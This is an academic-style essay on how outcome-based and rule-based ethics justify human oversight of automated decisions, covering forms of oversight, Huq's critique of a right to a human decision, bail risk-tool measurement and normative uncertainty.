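# Outcome-based and rule-based justifications for human oversight of automated decisions

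## What is being justified, and the two kinds of justification

An automated decision, as the term is used here, is a decision about a person that a machine's output settles, or would settle if nobody intervened. Human oversight means giving someone a part in making that decision. Benefit agencies use such outputs to look for fraud, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to read scans, and lenders to price credit. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes human oversight as a centrepiece of ethical guidelines and legislation around the world, and both European and American law require it for some decisions.

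The usual reason for requiring human oversight is that machines make mistakes and people can catch them. That reason weakens when the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites a laboratory task in which participants had to tell deceptive hotel reviews from honest ones. The AI system was right 86% of the time, while participants working without it were right 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. Spotting fake reviews is very different from deciding who gets a pension, but a gap that large in any task makes a human check harder to justify. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that the people whose failings motivated the system end up supervising it.

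Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a benefit and all of them qualify. A machine wrongly refuses 5% of them, or 500 people. Caseworkers deciding the same applications on their own would wrongly refuse more. The example leaves out wrong payments to people who do not qualify. It deliberately favours the machine, so that any argument for keeping a person that still holds cannot depend on the machine being worse than the staff. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that people have a claim to a good decision, not to a human one, and on these figures the machine looks like the better decider. Whether adding a caseworker to the machine would reduce or increase the number of wrongful refusals is a separate, empirical question.

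### Forms of oversight

"Keeping a person" covers several arrangements. In the most familiar one, a caseworker decides each application and treats the machine's output as advice. The caseworker has full formal authority, but *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that the system can still shift attention, confidence and responsibility in ways that shape the judgment. For example, a caseworker who opens a file already marked "refuse" begins the review with that recommendation in mind.

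With a human in the loop, the machine's decision takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, it takes effect unless a person intervenes. In both arrangements, the person may override the machine by replacing its decision with a different one. The two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the caseworker goes on holiday, no refusals or payments go out under the first arrangement, while the 500 wrong refusals still go out under the second.

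Volume also matters, because approving all 10,000 decisions at five minutes a file would take one caseworker about 830 hours, or some 21 working weeks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. Watching for exceptions preserves speed but relies on vigilance, which also declines.

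Review on appeal starts only when the affected person objects, so it depends heavily on whether that person knows there is something to object to. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe how the MIDAS system at Michigan's unemployment agency flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody was monitoring. When no answer came, it began to take their tax refunds and wages without any staff involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of findings that a person had reviewed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of review, since the two sets of cases may have differed, and 44% is still a high error rate. But the case shows the risk of relying on a safeguard that waits for the affected person to respond.

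Finally, a person may supervise the system as a whole, setting objectives, watching error rates and having the machine adjusted, without reviewing individual files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* places this person "over" the loop and notes that they see individual harm late. By the time a supervisor finds the 5% figure in the annual statistics and can help next year's applicants, this year's 500 have already gone without the money.

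Writers on the subject use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Crootof and colleagues, for instance, count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in the loop", including people whom others would call "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to define the terms by the human's causal role. A human is in the loop if and only if no run of the process can effectively generate a decision without that human's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human is on the loop if and only if the process generates a decision by default, but that human could intervene to prevent, modify or override the decision or the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. For Baum and Laux, the human's role changes in kind when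 a system moves from "acts if the human approves" to "gives the human limited time to veto". An older scale of levels of automation treats that move as one more step towards machine authority.

The test sorts most of the arrangements. The caseworker who decides with advice and the caseworker who must approve both have constitutive roles. Corrective roles divide further by timing. Synchronous correction happens before a decision takes effect, even if that means holding a batch for several days. Asynchronous correction reviews past decisions in order to change later ones. Anticipatory correction sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. Supervision of the whole system is asynchronous or anticipatory. Appeals fit less well. If the agency suspends a refusal until the appeal is over, the review is synchronous. If the money has already stopped, the appeal repairs one past decision,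 which Baum and Laux's asynchronous mode doesn't cover because it changes only future decisions.

They also define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and positioned to consciously monitor operations and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce AI-induced risks. A caseworker who clicks "approve" 10,000 times without reading is in the loop by the first definition but is not an overseer by this third one. Baum and Laux also hold that oversight proper is always corrective, because a person the process needs in order to run is an actor within it. They allow that one person may hold both roles, and treat the combination as a design problem. Their use of "oversight" is stricter than ordinary usage, which covers all the arrangements above. On either usage, they are right that a person's place in the causal chain does not determine whether that person does any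 good.

### Results, rules and duties

Scholars disagree about what human oversight is for. Sterz and colleagues treat oversight only as a means, with risk reduction as its main objective. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person might fill, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, taking responsibility for it, slowing the process down, and preserving someone's job. Several of these have nothing to do with accuracy, and Crootof and colleagues remark that a regulator might want a person in the process regardless of performance, or even if performance suffers.

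The disagreement reflects two ways of justifying a practice. An outcome-based justification appeals to the results the practice produces, including results across many cases and over time. A rule-based justification appeals to a duty or right that holds even when violating it would give better results.

Outcome-based justifications draw on consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines as the view that normative properties, such as an act's being right or wrong, depend only on consequences. In the classic version, act consequentialism, an act is right if and only if it produces more net good (the total good for everyone minus the total bad) than any other act available. An act consequentialist in charge of the 10,000 applications would compare how many wrong refusals each arrangement would produce, the hardship those refusals would cause, the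 weeks of delay and the cost of the staff, and choose the arrangement with the best overall result. Some consequentialists also count fairness or the fulfilment of rights among the good results, so one of them could treat every machine-made refusal, even a correct one, as bad in itself. That badness would still be weighed against other consequences. If all such refusals were equally bad, accepting 100 of them would be justified if it prevented 101.

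Few consequentialists recommend doing this calculation case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons. People often lack the information they need, gathering it may take more time and effort than the decision is worth, and they miscalculate, especially when biased or hurried. The fourth reason, which is more controversial, is that nobody could trust a person who kept promises only when the calculation favoured it. A caseworker who skipped the human check whenever it looked pointless would face all four problems. These problems make rule consequentialism appealing, since it holds that an act is wrong if and only if the rules with the best consequences forbid it.

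A rule consequentialist would therefore take a general rule, such as one that no refusal takes effect until a person has read the file, and compare a society that accepts it with a society that accepts an alternative. Acceptance can itself have benefits; for example, the rule might reassure the 9,500 applicants whom the machine would have paid anyway. Getting people to accept a rule also has drawbacks, which the encyclopedia illustrates with numbers. A simple moral code is worth *n* once people accept it, but teaching it subtracts 1, leaving *n* − 1. A more demanding code is worth *n* + 5, but teaching it subtracts 7, leaving *n* − 2, so the simple code is better. A review rule that worked only with long and expensive training could lose to an alternative for the same reason.

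The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, in the most familiar forms of deontology, no effects, however good, can justify certain choices. Agent-centred versions stress the duties of the person acting, and patient-centred versions stress the rights of the person acted upon. One such right might be the claimed right to a human decision, which is a right not to have certain decisions about oneself made wholly by a machine. Someone who believes in this right would ask what the agency owes each applicant, and could not work that out from the 5% figure.

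The encyclopedia adds that people owe deontological duties to particular individuals, which helps to explain who has standing to complain. If we judge by the outcome of each case, only the 500 have a grievance. If there is a right to a human decision and it covers every decision, all 10,000 have a grievance, including those who got their money on time. That seems too broad, and a defender of the right would more plausibly limit it to refusals. But the limited right would also protect someone outside the example, an applicant whom the machine correctly turned down. A more accurate procedure would not have helped this applicant, so if they have a complaint, it cannot come from the outcome of their case.

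People call both a rule with good results and a duty that holds regardless of results "rule-based", and the two are easy to confuse because they can recommend the same conduct. Imagine that the agency's director and its lawyer both support the rule that a person must read every file before a refusal. The director supports it because it has cut wrong refusals and kept the public's trust. The lawyer supports it because, in the lawyer's view, the agency owes it to applicants. Neither would let a caseworker skip a file that looked hopeless. Now suppose the machine improves until the reading only adds delay and a few fresh mistakes, and applicants would trust the agency just as much without it. The director has no reason left to keep the rule. The lawyer's reason is untouched. Rule consequentialism, despite its name, belongs with the director, among the outcome-based justifications. (Neither position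 has anything to do with "rule-based" software, which runs on instructions that programmers write out by hand.)

The lawyer's position has the awkward consequence that an agency must not breach the right even to prevent more breaches by others. Suppose that by automating its own refusals, the agency could lend caseworkers to two other agencies that would otherwise automate theirs. A consequentialist who counts rights among the results would accept this arrangement, since one agency would breach the right instead of two. A typical deontologist would refuse, because each agent's duty is to avoid committing the breach, not to minimise breaches overall. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and the encyclopedia ranks it as perhaps the most prominent weakness of such theories.

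### Procedures and their outcomes

The political philosopher John Rawls draws a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) between three ways a fair procedure can relate to a just result. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure sure to reach it. For example, a cake will be divided equally if the person who cuts it takes the last piece. In imperfect procedural justice, the standard exists but no procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, which should convict defendants if and only if they committed the offence, but can convict an innocent person even when everyone conducts it properly. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and a fair procedure makes whatever result it produces fair, as with the winnings and losses from a series of fair bets. According to the entry *Procedural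 justice* in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* (ed. Jon Mandle and David Reidy, 2014), just outcomes make the procedure just in the first two kinds, while in the third the just procedure makes the outcomes just.

The 10,000 applications are a case of imperfect procedural justice. The law fixes in advance who qualifies, but no procedure identifies everyone who does. Buijsman argues that writers who think accuracy is enough are in effect relying on this model, in which a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough, so a more accurate machine should be a more just procedure. Rawls's text gives this inference only limited support, because he says the rules of a trial should serve the discovery of truth in a way "consistent with the other ends of the law", which leaves room for aims besides accuracy. He also calls the wrong verdict of a proper trial a miscarriage of justice. By the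 same reasoning, the 500 have still not received what the law entitles them to, even if the procedure was sound.

Rawls observes that utilitarians treat society's basic institutions as imperfect procedures, because they always have a separate standard to judge by, the greatest net satisfaction. Pure procedural justice, for those who accept it, covers cases with no such standard. For example, a panel might award hardship grants at its discretion, with no legal test for the correct award. If an award is fair because the panel heard the applicant and deliberated, then "fewer errors" has no clear meaning, and even a machine that predicted the panel's awards perfectly would not make an award fair. Rawls explicitly says that a fair procedure makes its result fair only when somebody actually carries it out; it is not enough that the procedure could have led to that result. Few public decisions are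 likely to be purely of this kind, since even a hardship panel can make a plainly bad award. More often, the law settles part of the answer and leaves the rest to whoever decides, and an error rate like the machine's 5% can measure only the part that the law has settled.

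## The argument that whoever decides better should decide

If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers it would replace, it seems natural to let it decide. The better-decision argument puts this in terms of rights, holding that people have a right to a good decision but not to a human decision-maker. The argument has four premises, only one of which concerns how machines perform.

1. A public agency owes the people it decides about good decisions, meaning decisions that are correct, consistent, unbiased and adequately reasoned.
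2. Whether a decision is good does not depend on whether a person or a machine made it.
3. For some kinds of decision, a machine does better on these qualities than any available arrangement with a person in it.
4. Nobody has a right to a worse procedure when a better one is available.
5. Therefore, for those kinds of decision, nobody has a right to a human decision.

The third premise is empirical and harder to establish than it looks, because the machine must outperform both unaided caseworkers and the combination of machine and reviewer. The philosophical dispute is mostly about the second premise. The lawyer who thinks the agency owes applicants a human reading of their files would reject it. The conclusion removes only one objection to automation, so an agency could accept it and still keep its caseworkers for other reasons.

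*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, Virginia Law Review, 2020) is the fullest defence of this position. Huq considers decisions by which the state gives benefits to individuals or coerces them, such as welfare and bail. Because people choose a machine's training data, inputs and objective, every machine decision already involves humans. Huq therefore argues that the right adds something only if it requires human judgment after the machine has classified a particular person. Huq tests four possible grounds for requiring that and concludes that none of them justifies a general right. Huq does not count "dignity" or "autonomy" as grounds by themselves, because they mean too little without a fuller theory, and cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using "dignity" in five different senses.

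### Huq's four grounds

The most obvious ground for choosing between a human and a machine is accuracy. Huq observes that American courts do not promise anyone a true verdict. Even proof beyond reasonable doubt tolerates some wrongful convictions, and a procedure satisfies the constitution if it keeps errors across all cases acceptably low. By that standard, machines often do better than people at tasks both can perform. One study that Huq cites estimated that moving arraignment decisions in domestic violence cases from judges to a machine could cut repeat offending among those released from 20% to 10%, although other researchers doubt that anyone can predict violence by individuals. Huq takes seriously the worry that a machine's errors may fall more heavily on one race than another, but people can spread their errors just as unfairly while making more of them. Accuracy therefore supports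 a human decision only where the human is more accurate.

Huq doubts that the interests of the affected person justify requiring a human decision, though they look more promising. Someone might want to take part in a decision whether or not it changes the result. Huq looks for this interest in the American right to counsel, which lets criminal defendants choose a lawyer or represent themselves even if doing so gains them nothing. He reads the law as protecting the choice of an agent rather than personal involvement, since most defendants act through a lawyer and the rest must follow the court's formalities. A human hearing can also be disrespectful. An overworked official may rank an applicant in minutes, air their failings and take a dislike to them, and some people would rather deal with a machine. Huq suspects that the remaining wish for a person is "little more than an aesthetic preference",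 which our children may not share. An applicant might also hope for mercy, but nobody can claim it as a right because it is discretionary.

These replies vary in strength. Whether hearings humiliate people is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies between offices. The right to counsel shows what American law protects, which Huq admits is only a rough guide to what matters morally. In a footnote, Huq also concedes having no complete answer to the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who argues that the law's moral claim on citizens' allegiance depends on their taking part as responsible equals. Huq does not find this compelling, but says a full reply would need a theory of the state's legitimacy, which the article does not offer. The concession matters because Allan's claim concerns the standing of the person judged, so no improvement in the machine would answer it.

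Participation can also change results, because applicants know things that the agency doesn't. Huq borrows an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. It seems obvious that someone in her position should be able to reach a person.

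Huq resists the inference, partly because reviewers also make errors. The federal sentencing guidelines worked as a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory and so gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then nearly doubled in some jurisdictions. Reviewing only the machine's refusals doesn't remove the problem. Huq expects appeals from "Elizabeth Taylors", who do not qualify but can tell a good story, as well as from Catherine Taylors. Wealth and education may predict whether someone appeals better than the merits of the case do, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell the honest from the dishonest.

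To see what this objection can establish, suppose that 1,000 ineligible people apply alongside the 10,000 eligible applicants in the earlier example, and the machine correctly refuses them all. Of the 500 people it wrongly refused, 250 appeal and the reviewer reinstates 200. Of the 1,000 it rightly refused, 600 appeal and the reviewer mistakenly pays 210. Review has removed 200 errors and added 210. If the reviewer had mistakenly paid only 60, review would have removed a net 140 errors. Whether review raises the number of errors therefore depends on who appeals and how good the reviewer is. This count also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Huq rightly points out that money paid to someone ineligible could have gone to someone in need. Even so, an agency might reasonably accept 210 wrongful payments to correct 200 wrongful refusals.

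Huq adds that legal rules often fix in advance which facts are relevant, in which case nothing else an applicant says can matter. That is true of an applicant who wants to raise a new consideration, but Taylor's complaint was that the agency had false information about her, which can happen even when the relevant facts are fixed. Huq would improve the data and audit the whole system, since correcting errors one at a time may delay the repair. Huq would therefore ask whether a flawed system classified Taylor, not whether it made a mistake in her case. But Taylor needed somewhere to live, so her case supports a right to prompt correction of one's own record. It does not quite support a right to a human decision, because an automated check against better records might also have cleared her.

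The third ground concerns how the state acts. People often say that the state owes them reasons for what it does to them and should judge them as individuals. Huq replies that officials do many things without giving reasons, from stopping people in the street to declining to hear an appeal. He adds that where the state does owe reasons, designers have already supplied them by choosing what the machine should predict and from which data. But those are reasons for having a certain rule, and a refused applicant may want to know why the rule went against them. This raises the question of whether explanation is a duty in itself.

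Considering the demand for individual treatment, Huq argues that all judgment relies on generalisation to some degree, and that machines can use individual facts just as officials can use statistics. But only some evidence depends on what actually happened in the case at hand. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes on that basis that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Had the screen been red, the friend would probably have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Huq allows that this difference matters when the state assigns responsibility for a past act, because penalties based only on statistics don't depend on a person's conduct and so don't deter. It matters much less for predictions, which Huq says make up most of the state's uses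 of machine learning.

Huq then argues that the interest in deterrence belongs to the state, so the individual has no complaint. This seems too quick. If an agency finds someone guilty of fraud on evidence that would have been the same had they been innocent, that person has a complaint of their own, regardless of the effect on deterrence. Michigan's MIDAS system made findings of this type, about past fraud rather than future risk. But the complaint is about the evidence, so it would also apply to a caseworker who relied on the same statistics.

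The last ground for requiring a human decider is harm beyond the individual case. Requiring a person to decide makes coercion slower and more expensive, which may keep the state from using it too freely. Human deciders can also keep legal standards open to revision, and machines may shift power towards the large organisations that own them. Huq shares several of these concerns but doubts that an individual right is a good remedy, because it works only when scattered and often vulnerable people invoke it. Audits, or measures that break up concentrations of power, would address the harm more directly. Huq therefore thinks the wider harms can lend the right only "collateral support".

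That phrase points to a gap in Huq's method, which asks whether each ground can justify a general right by itself. The four grounds may be sufficient together even if none is sufficient alone, particularly for a narrow class of decisions, such as findings of fraud, where several of them apply. One can reject a general right to a human decision and still accept many specific rights to one.

### A right to a better decision, and a duty to automate

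Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. Huq uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a forecast calibrated when, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% risk go on to do what it predicted. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and it must also respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq leaves most of the detail to later work. Complaints under this right would be about the quality of the system, but an applicant would need access to the system's error rates and data to know whether the right had been violated.

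Huq argues that machines should not decide where the data are too thin, where no measurable proxy exists for what the agency cares about (a teacher's contribution, for example), or where the decision involves moral judgment. Huq presents these as technical limits, but the exclusion of moral judgment is ambiguous. If the reason is that machines make poor moral judgments, the case for excluding them weakens as they improve, and they have improved a great deal since 2020. But if machines should be excluded however good their judgments are, then it matters who decides, and the second premise is false.

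In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, administrative law scholar Cary Coglianese restates Huq's conclusion as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. If machines work better in the relevant respects, Coglianese sees at least a prima facie case against any right to a lower-quality human decision. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions.

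Consistency is a large part of the case for automating decisions. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) cites a study of the fifteen most active judges in one US disability benefits office. Some granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. Unless the judges received very different cases, an applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the claim. A machine would remove this variation, but consistency alone is not worth much, since a machine that refused every claim would also be perfectly consistent.

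Coglianese accepts that automation could leave government without empathy, and proposes a "right to human empathy" in place of a right to a human decision. Machines would make the decisions, and staff freed from that work would listen to people and help them.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and argues for a duty to automate where machines outperform people, and sometimes for a ban on human intervention. Lobel objects that lawmakers insist on human involvement most firmly where the stakes are highest, which is where avoidable errors do the most damage, and that they judge machines against perfection instead of against people. Lobel would compare machines and people on current performance, reach, opacity, the ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability.

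The comparison is fair, and the point about stakes is a good one about errors. But higher stakes also give the affected person more reason to want a hearing or someone to hold responsible, so they do not favour automation in every respect. Lobel's aviation example has a similar limit. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot, but the pilots remain on the loop, on board and able to intervene, and keeping an aircraft level does not involve judging anyone's entitlements.

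### Reliability in medicine

In medicine, the argument usually concerns systems whose workings nobody can explain. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex John London holds that accuracy should take priority over explanation where doctors do not understand the underlying causes. Medicine has often relied on treatments that worked for unknown reasons, and choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would leave some diseases undiagnosed. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues instead that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box.

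London's condition makes the argument hard to apply to benefits. An agency that cannot say which pension requirement an applicant failed to meet is in a different position from a doctor who does not know why a drug works, because legislators wrote the requirements, whereas nobody designed the causes of a disease.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor is justified in believing an opaque result if the process behind it yields trustworthy results most of the time, a view called computational reliabilism. Evidence that the process is reliable includes checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results are artefacts of the model, the system's track record, and expert judgment. A doctor could therefore trust a recommended dose of chemotherapy without being able to follow the calculation.

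Buijsman groups Durán and Jongsma with London as defenders of an outcome-based view, but they stop well short of full automation. Suppose a system correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, and they want people kept in the loop. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also stress the gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma write that one of their commentators' most common worries is that reliabilism is not enough for trust.

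A defender of the better-decision argument could reply that a hospital might settle the trade-off in advance and build it into the system, which may be enough for a policy on scarce appointments. If a machine that reads retinal photographs sends more of the right patients to a specialist, patients have some reason to accept its decisions as legitimate, including the mistaken ones. But overall accuracy may not be enough. If all 500 wrongful refusals in the benefits example fell on a minority of 2,000 applicants, the machine would be right 95% of the time overall but would wrongly refuse a quarter of that minority, who could reasonably reject it. Fair distribution is still a feature of outcomes, so a defender can answer this objection by amending the better-decision argument without abandoning it.

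### Turning grounds into qualities

Huq, Coglianese and Lobel answer objections in much the same way. They take something people value in human decisions, find a quality that it gives the decision, and ask whether a machine could supply that quality. This approach loses nothing when the value is accuracy or consistency, because neither requires a human to decide. If a caseworker is valuable only for catching errors, a machine that catches more of them is a full replacement.

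Coglianese's proposal only partly preserves an applicant's chance to be heard. An applicant could explain to a sympathetic official that the agency has confused them with someone else. If the official can only sympathise, the applicant does not get the correction they came for. If the official can correct the record and have the machine decide again, the new decision takes the applicant's information into account. But if the official can overrule the machine, the agency has brought back a human decision.

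Who makes a decision does not translate, because it is not a quality of the decision. Medical consent shows that it can still matter. Even if a program could perfectly predict which operation a patient would choose, a surgeon who relied on the prediction without asking would wrong the patient. The second premise is therefore not true of every decision. But consent protects the patient's authority over their own body. A benefits applicant has no such authority over the claim, and the caseworker has no personal stake in it. Jury trial is a closer case, because the accused has a right to be judged by strangers. Huq accepts that the American constitution probably rules out a machine verdict on guilt, but treats this as possible evidence of a moral intuition rather than as an argument.

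Anyone who defends a right to a human decision on this basis still has to explain why an official's judgment is worth having when the official may be tired, hurried and less accurate than the machine. The reason might be the relation between the person who judges and the person judged, or the need for someone who can answer for a refusal. If either reason holds, cutting the machine's error rate from 5% to 1% would not resolve the objection to automated decisions.

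## What it means to say that a machine decides better

The better-decision argument applies only if a machine does better than any available arrangement that includes a person. "Better" was easy to define in the benefits example, because the law fixes who qualifies and the only mistakes counted were wrongful refusals. It is harder to define for bail. To say that a machine decides bail better than a judge, someone must first choose which outcome it should get right, how bad each kind of mistake is, and how to measure how often the machine makes each kind.

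Nobody can settle these choices by comparing results, because deciding which results are better depends on having already made the choices. A court could try a strict bail policy one year and a lenient one the next, then count the crimes and the days people spent in jail. To say which year went better, it would still have to decide how many days of detaining a harmless person are worth accepting to prevent one crime.

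### What the machine predicts

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on the risk tools that inform bail, sentencing and parole decisions, mostly in the United States. The tools predict rearrest, failure to appear in court, or a new conviction, which only approximate what a court cares about. Rearrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what people do, and rearrest records miss unreported offences and include mistaken arrests of innocent people. Failure to appear includes both defendants who fled the country and those whose bus broke down. A tool could therefore predict rearrest better than any judge and still be worse than a judge at identifying dangerous people.

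Judges may also have aims that no prediction covers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention deterrence and retribution, which can lead a judge to depart from a forecast without disputing it. A study that scores every such departure as a bad prediction evaluates the judge on a goal the judge wasn't pursuing.

The target can also be human judgment. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of *Fairness and machine learning*, describes systems that learn to reproduce people's informal judgments, such as software that grades essays the way human graders did. Accuracy then means agreement with the graders. Any disagreement counts as the software's error, even if the grader was wrong, so this measure can never show that the software grades better. Likewise, if a benefits agency tested its machine against caseworkers' past decisions, the machine's 5% would be a rate of disagreement. To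 find the error rate, someone would have to establish independently who qualified.

### How bad each mistake is

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 100 would commit a serious offence if released. A cautious system detains 80 of those 100, along with 180 of the 900 harmless defendants. A lenient system detains 50 of the 100 and 60 of the 900. The court could also release everyone, which requires no machine. In the table, each wrongful detention counts as one unit of harm and each wrongful release as either two units or ten.

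| Policy | Wrongful detentions | Wrongful releases | Correct decisions | Harm if a release counts 2 | Harm if a release counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious system | 180 | 20 | 80% | 220 | 380 |
| Lenient system | 60 | 50 | 89% | 160 | 560 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 100 | 90% | 200 | 1,000 |

If a wrongful release is twice as bad as a wrongful detention, the lenient system is best and the cautious one is worst. If it is ten times as bad, the cautious system is best. The cautious system does less harm than the lenient one at ratios above four, because it wrongly detains 120 more people to avoid 30 wrongful releases. Accuracy doesn't help to choose between them. Releasing everyone gets the most decisions right, but at a ratio of ten it does by far the most harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about real data. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never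 predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

The cautious and lenient systems could be the same model at two settings. Risk tools typically produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a defendant counts as high risk. Lowering it means detaining more dangerous people but also more harmless ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

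Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises how well a tool separates people who go on to reoffend from people who don't, across all possible thresholds. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found scores between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. A model with the two settings in the table would score about 0.82, so real tools face worse trade-offs. AUC is useful for comparing models, but a court has to pick one threshold, which means deciding how many wrongful detentions to accept for each wrongful release avoided.

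A defender of machine decisions has two good replies. First, a machine that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than judges do is better at any ratio, so nobody needs to agree on one. Second, where reducing one kind of mistake increases the other, a legislature could set the ratio, which would give the standard for "better" democratic authority. But a law that refers only to "danger" or "flight risk" contains no ratio. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that programmers who have to automate an imprecise policy may fill the gaps themselves, and in effect take over the authority to define it. That doesn't mean the judge in each case should fill them, since judges who weigh the two mistakes differently will treat similar defendants differently.

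### Outcomes that nobody observes

The table assumes that someone knows what all 1,000 defendants would do if released. Real courts never know this, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome, or "label".

Suppose that judges released 700 defendants and detained 300. A machine would also have detained 300, but it would have released 100 of the people the judges detained and detained 100 of the people they released. The records show that police rearrested 20 of the 100 people whom only the machine would have detained, so it would have prevented 20 rearrests. The number it would have caused by releasing the other 100 has to be estimated. If those people had behaved like released defendants with similar records, 8% of whom were rearrested, the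 machine would have caused eight rearrests, 12 fewer than it prevented. But the judges may have noticed things that the database lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo (examples from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). If the judges were right about such signs and the true figure was 30%, the machine would have caused 30 rearrests, ten more than it prevented.

Both explanations fit all of the court's records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges also respond to fatigue and to a defendant's demeanour, which may have little or nothing to do with risk. So the judges' extra information might be valuable or worthless, and the comparison was supposed to determine which.

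Researchers can partly avoid the problem by comparing judges. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and the court can see what those people did. The method provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains. Experiments avoid the problem by giving people and machines the same information about cases with known outcomes, but this information leaves out much of what a judge sees in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons of human and machine prediction have given mixed results.

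Selective labels also make wrongful releases easier to see than wrongful detentions. A wrongful release may lead to a crime and a news story, while a wrongful detention looks just like a justified one. A court that adjusted its system in response to visible mistakes would therefore tend to detain more and more people.

This problem is less serious for benefits decisions. Refusing an application doesn't change whether the applicant qualified, so an auditor can reopen the file and check. But the problem recurs when an agency investigates only the people its machine flags for fraud, because it doesn't find out whether anyone else committed fraud.

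### Uncertainty about what to aim for

Even if the measurement problems were solvable, someone would still have to choose the target and the weights. In *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), the legal scholar Courtney Cox objects to making that choice once and building it into a machine. (Hercules is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's name for an ideal judge.) Cox's objection rests on normative uncertainty, the uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains when all the facts are known. A court that knew exactly what each of the 1,000 defendants would do if released could still be unsure whether a wrongful release is twice as bad as a wrongful detention or ten times as bad.

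Cox distinguishes normative uncertainty from disagreement, since a judge sitting alone can be unsure. It also differs from the technical problem of value alignment, which is getting a machine to do what people want. In a children's television show that Cox describes, the children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and the robot puts the children in the trash. The children knew what they wanted but gave bad instructions, whereas people with normative uncertainty might give perfect instructions for the wrong thing.

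According to Cox, better-decision arguments assume that people in this position should "just pick" the most plausible theory of what a judge ought to do and have the machine follow it. Cox argues that doing so is irrational in two ways.

The first problem with following only the most probable theory is that it violates dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. Suppose an application for benefits arrives a day late. The agency is 51% confident in a reading of the law that lets it either accept or reject late applications, and 49% confident in a reading that requires it to accept them. Accepting is right on both readings, while rejecting has a 49% chance of being wrong. A machine that follows only the first reading has no basis for preferring either option, so it may reject the application.

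Picking one theory also ignores the stakes. In Cox's second case, the favoured theory has at least a 90% chance of being correct, but following it would be a huge mistake if the other theory is correct. Imagine that the applicant missed the deadline by a month because they were in hospital. The agency is 90% confident that it should refuse, in which case paying would be a minor mistake, with a badness of 1. It is 10% confident that refusing would be a grave injustice, with a badness of 50. The expected badness of paying is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and that of refusing is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The agency should therefore pay, even though it thinks refusal is probably correct. A machine that used only the favoured theory would refuse, because it would not take into account the 10% chance of a grave injustice.

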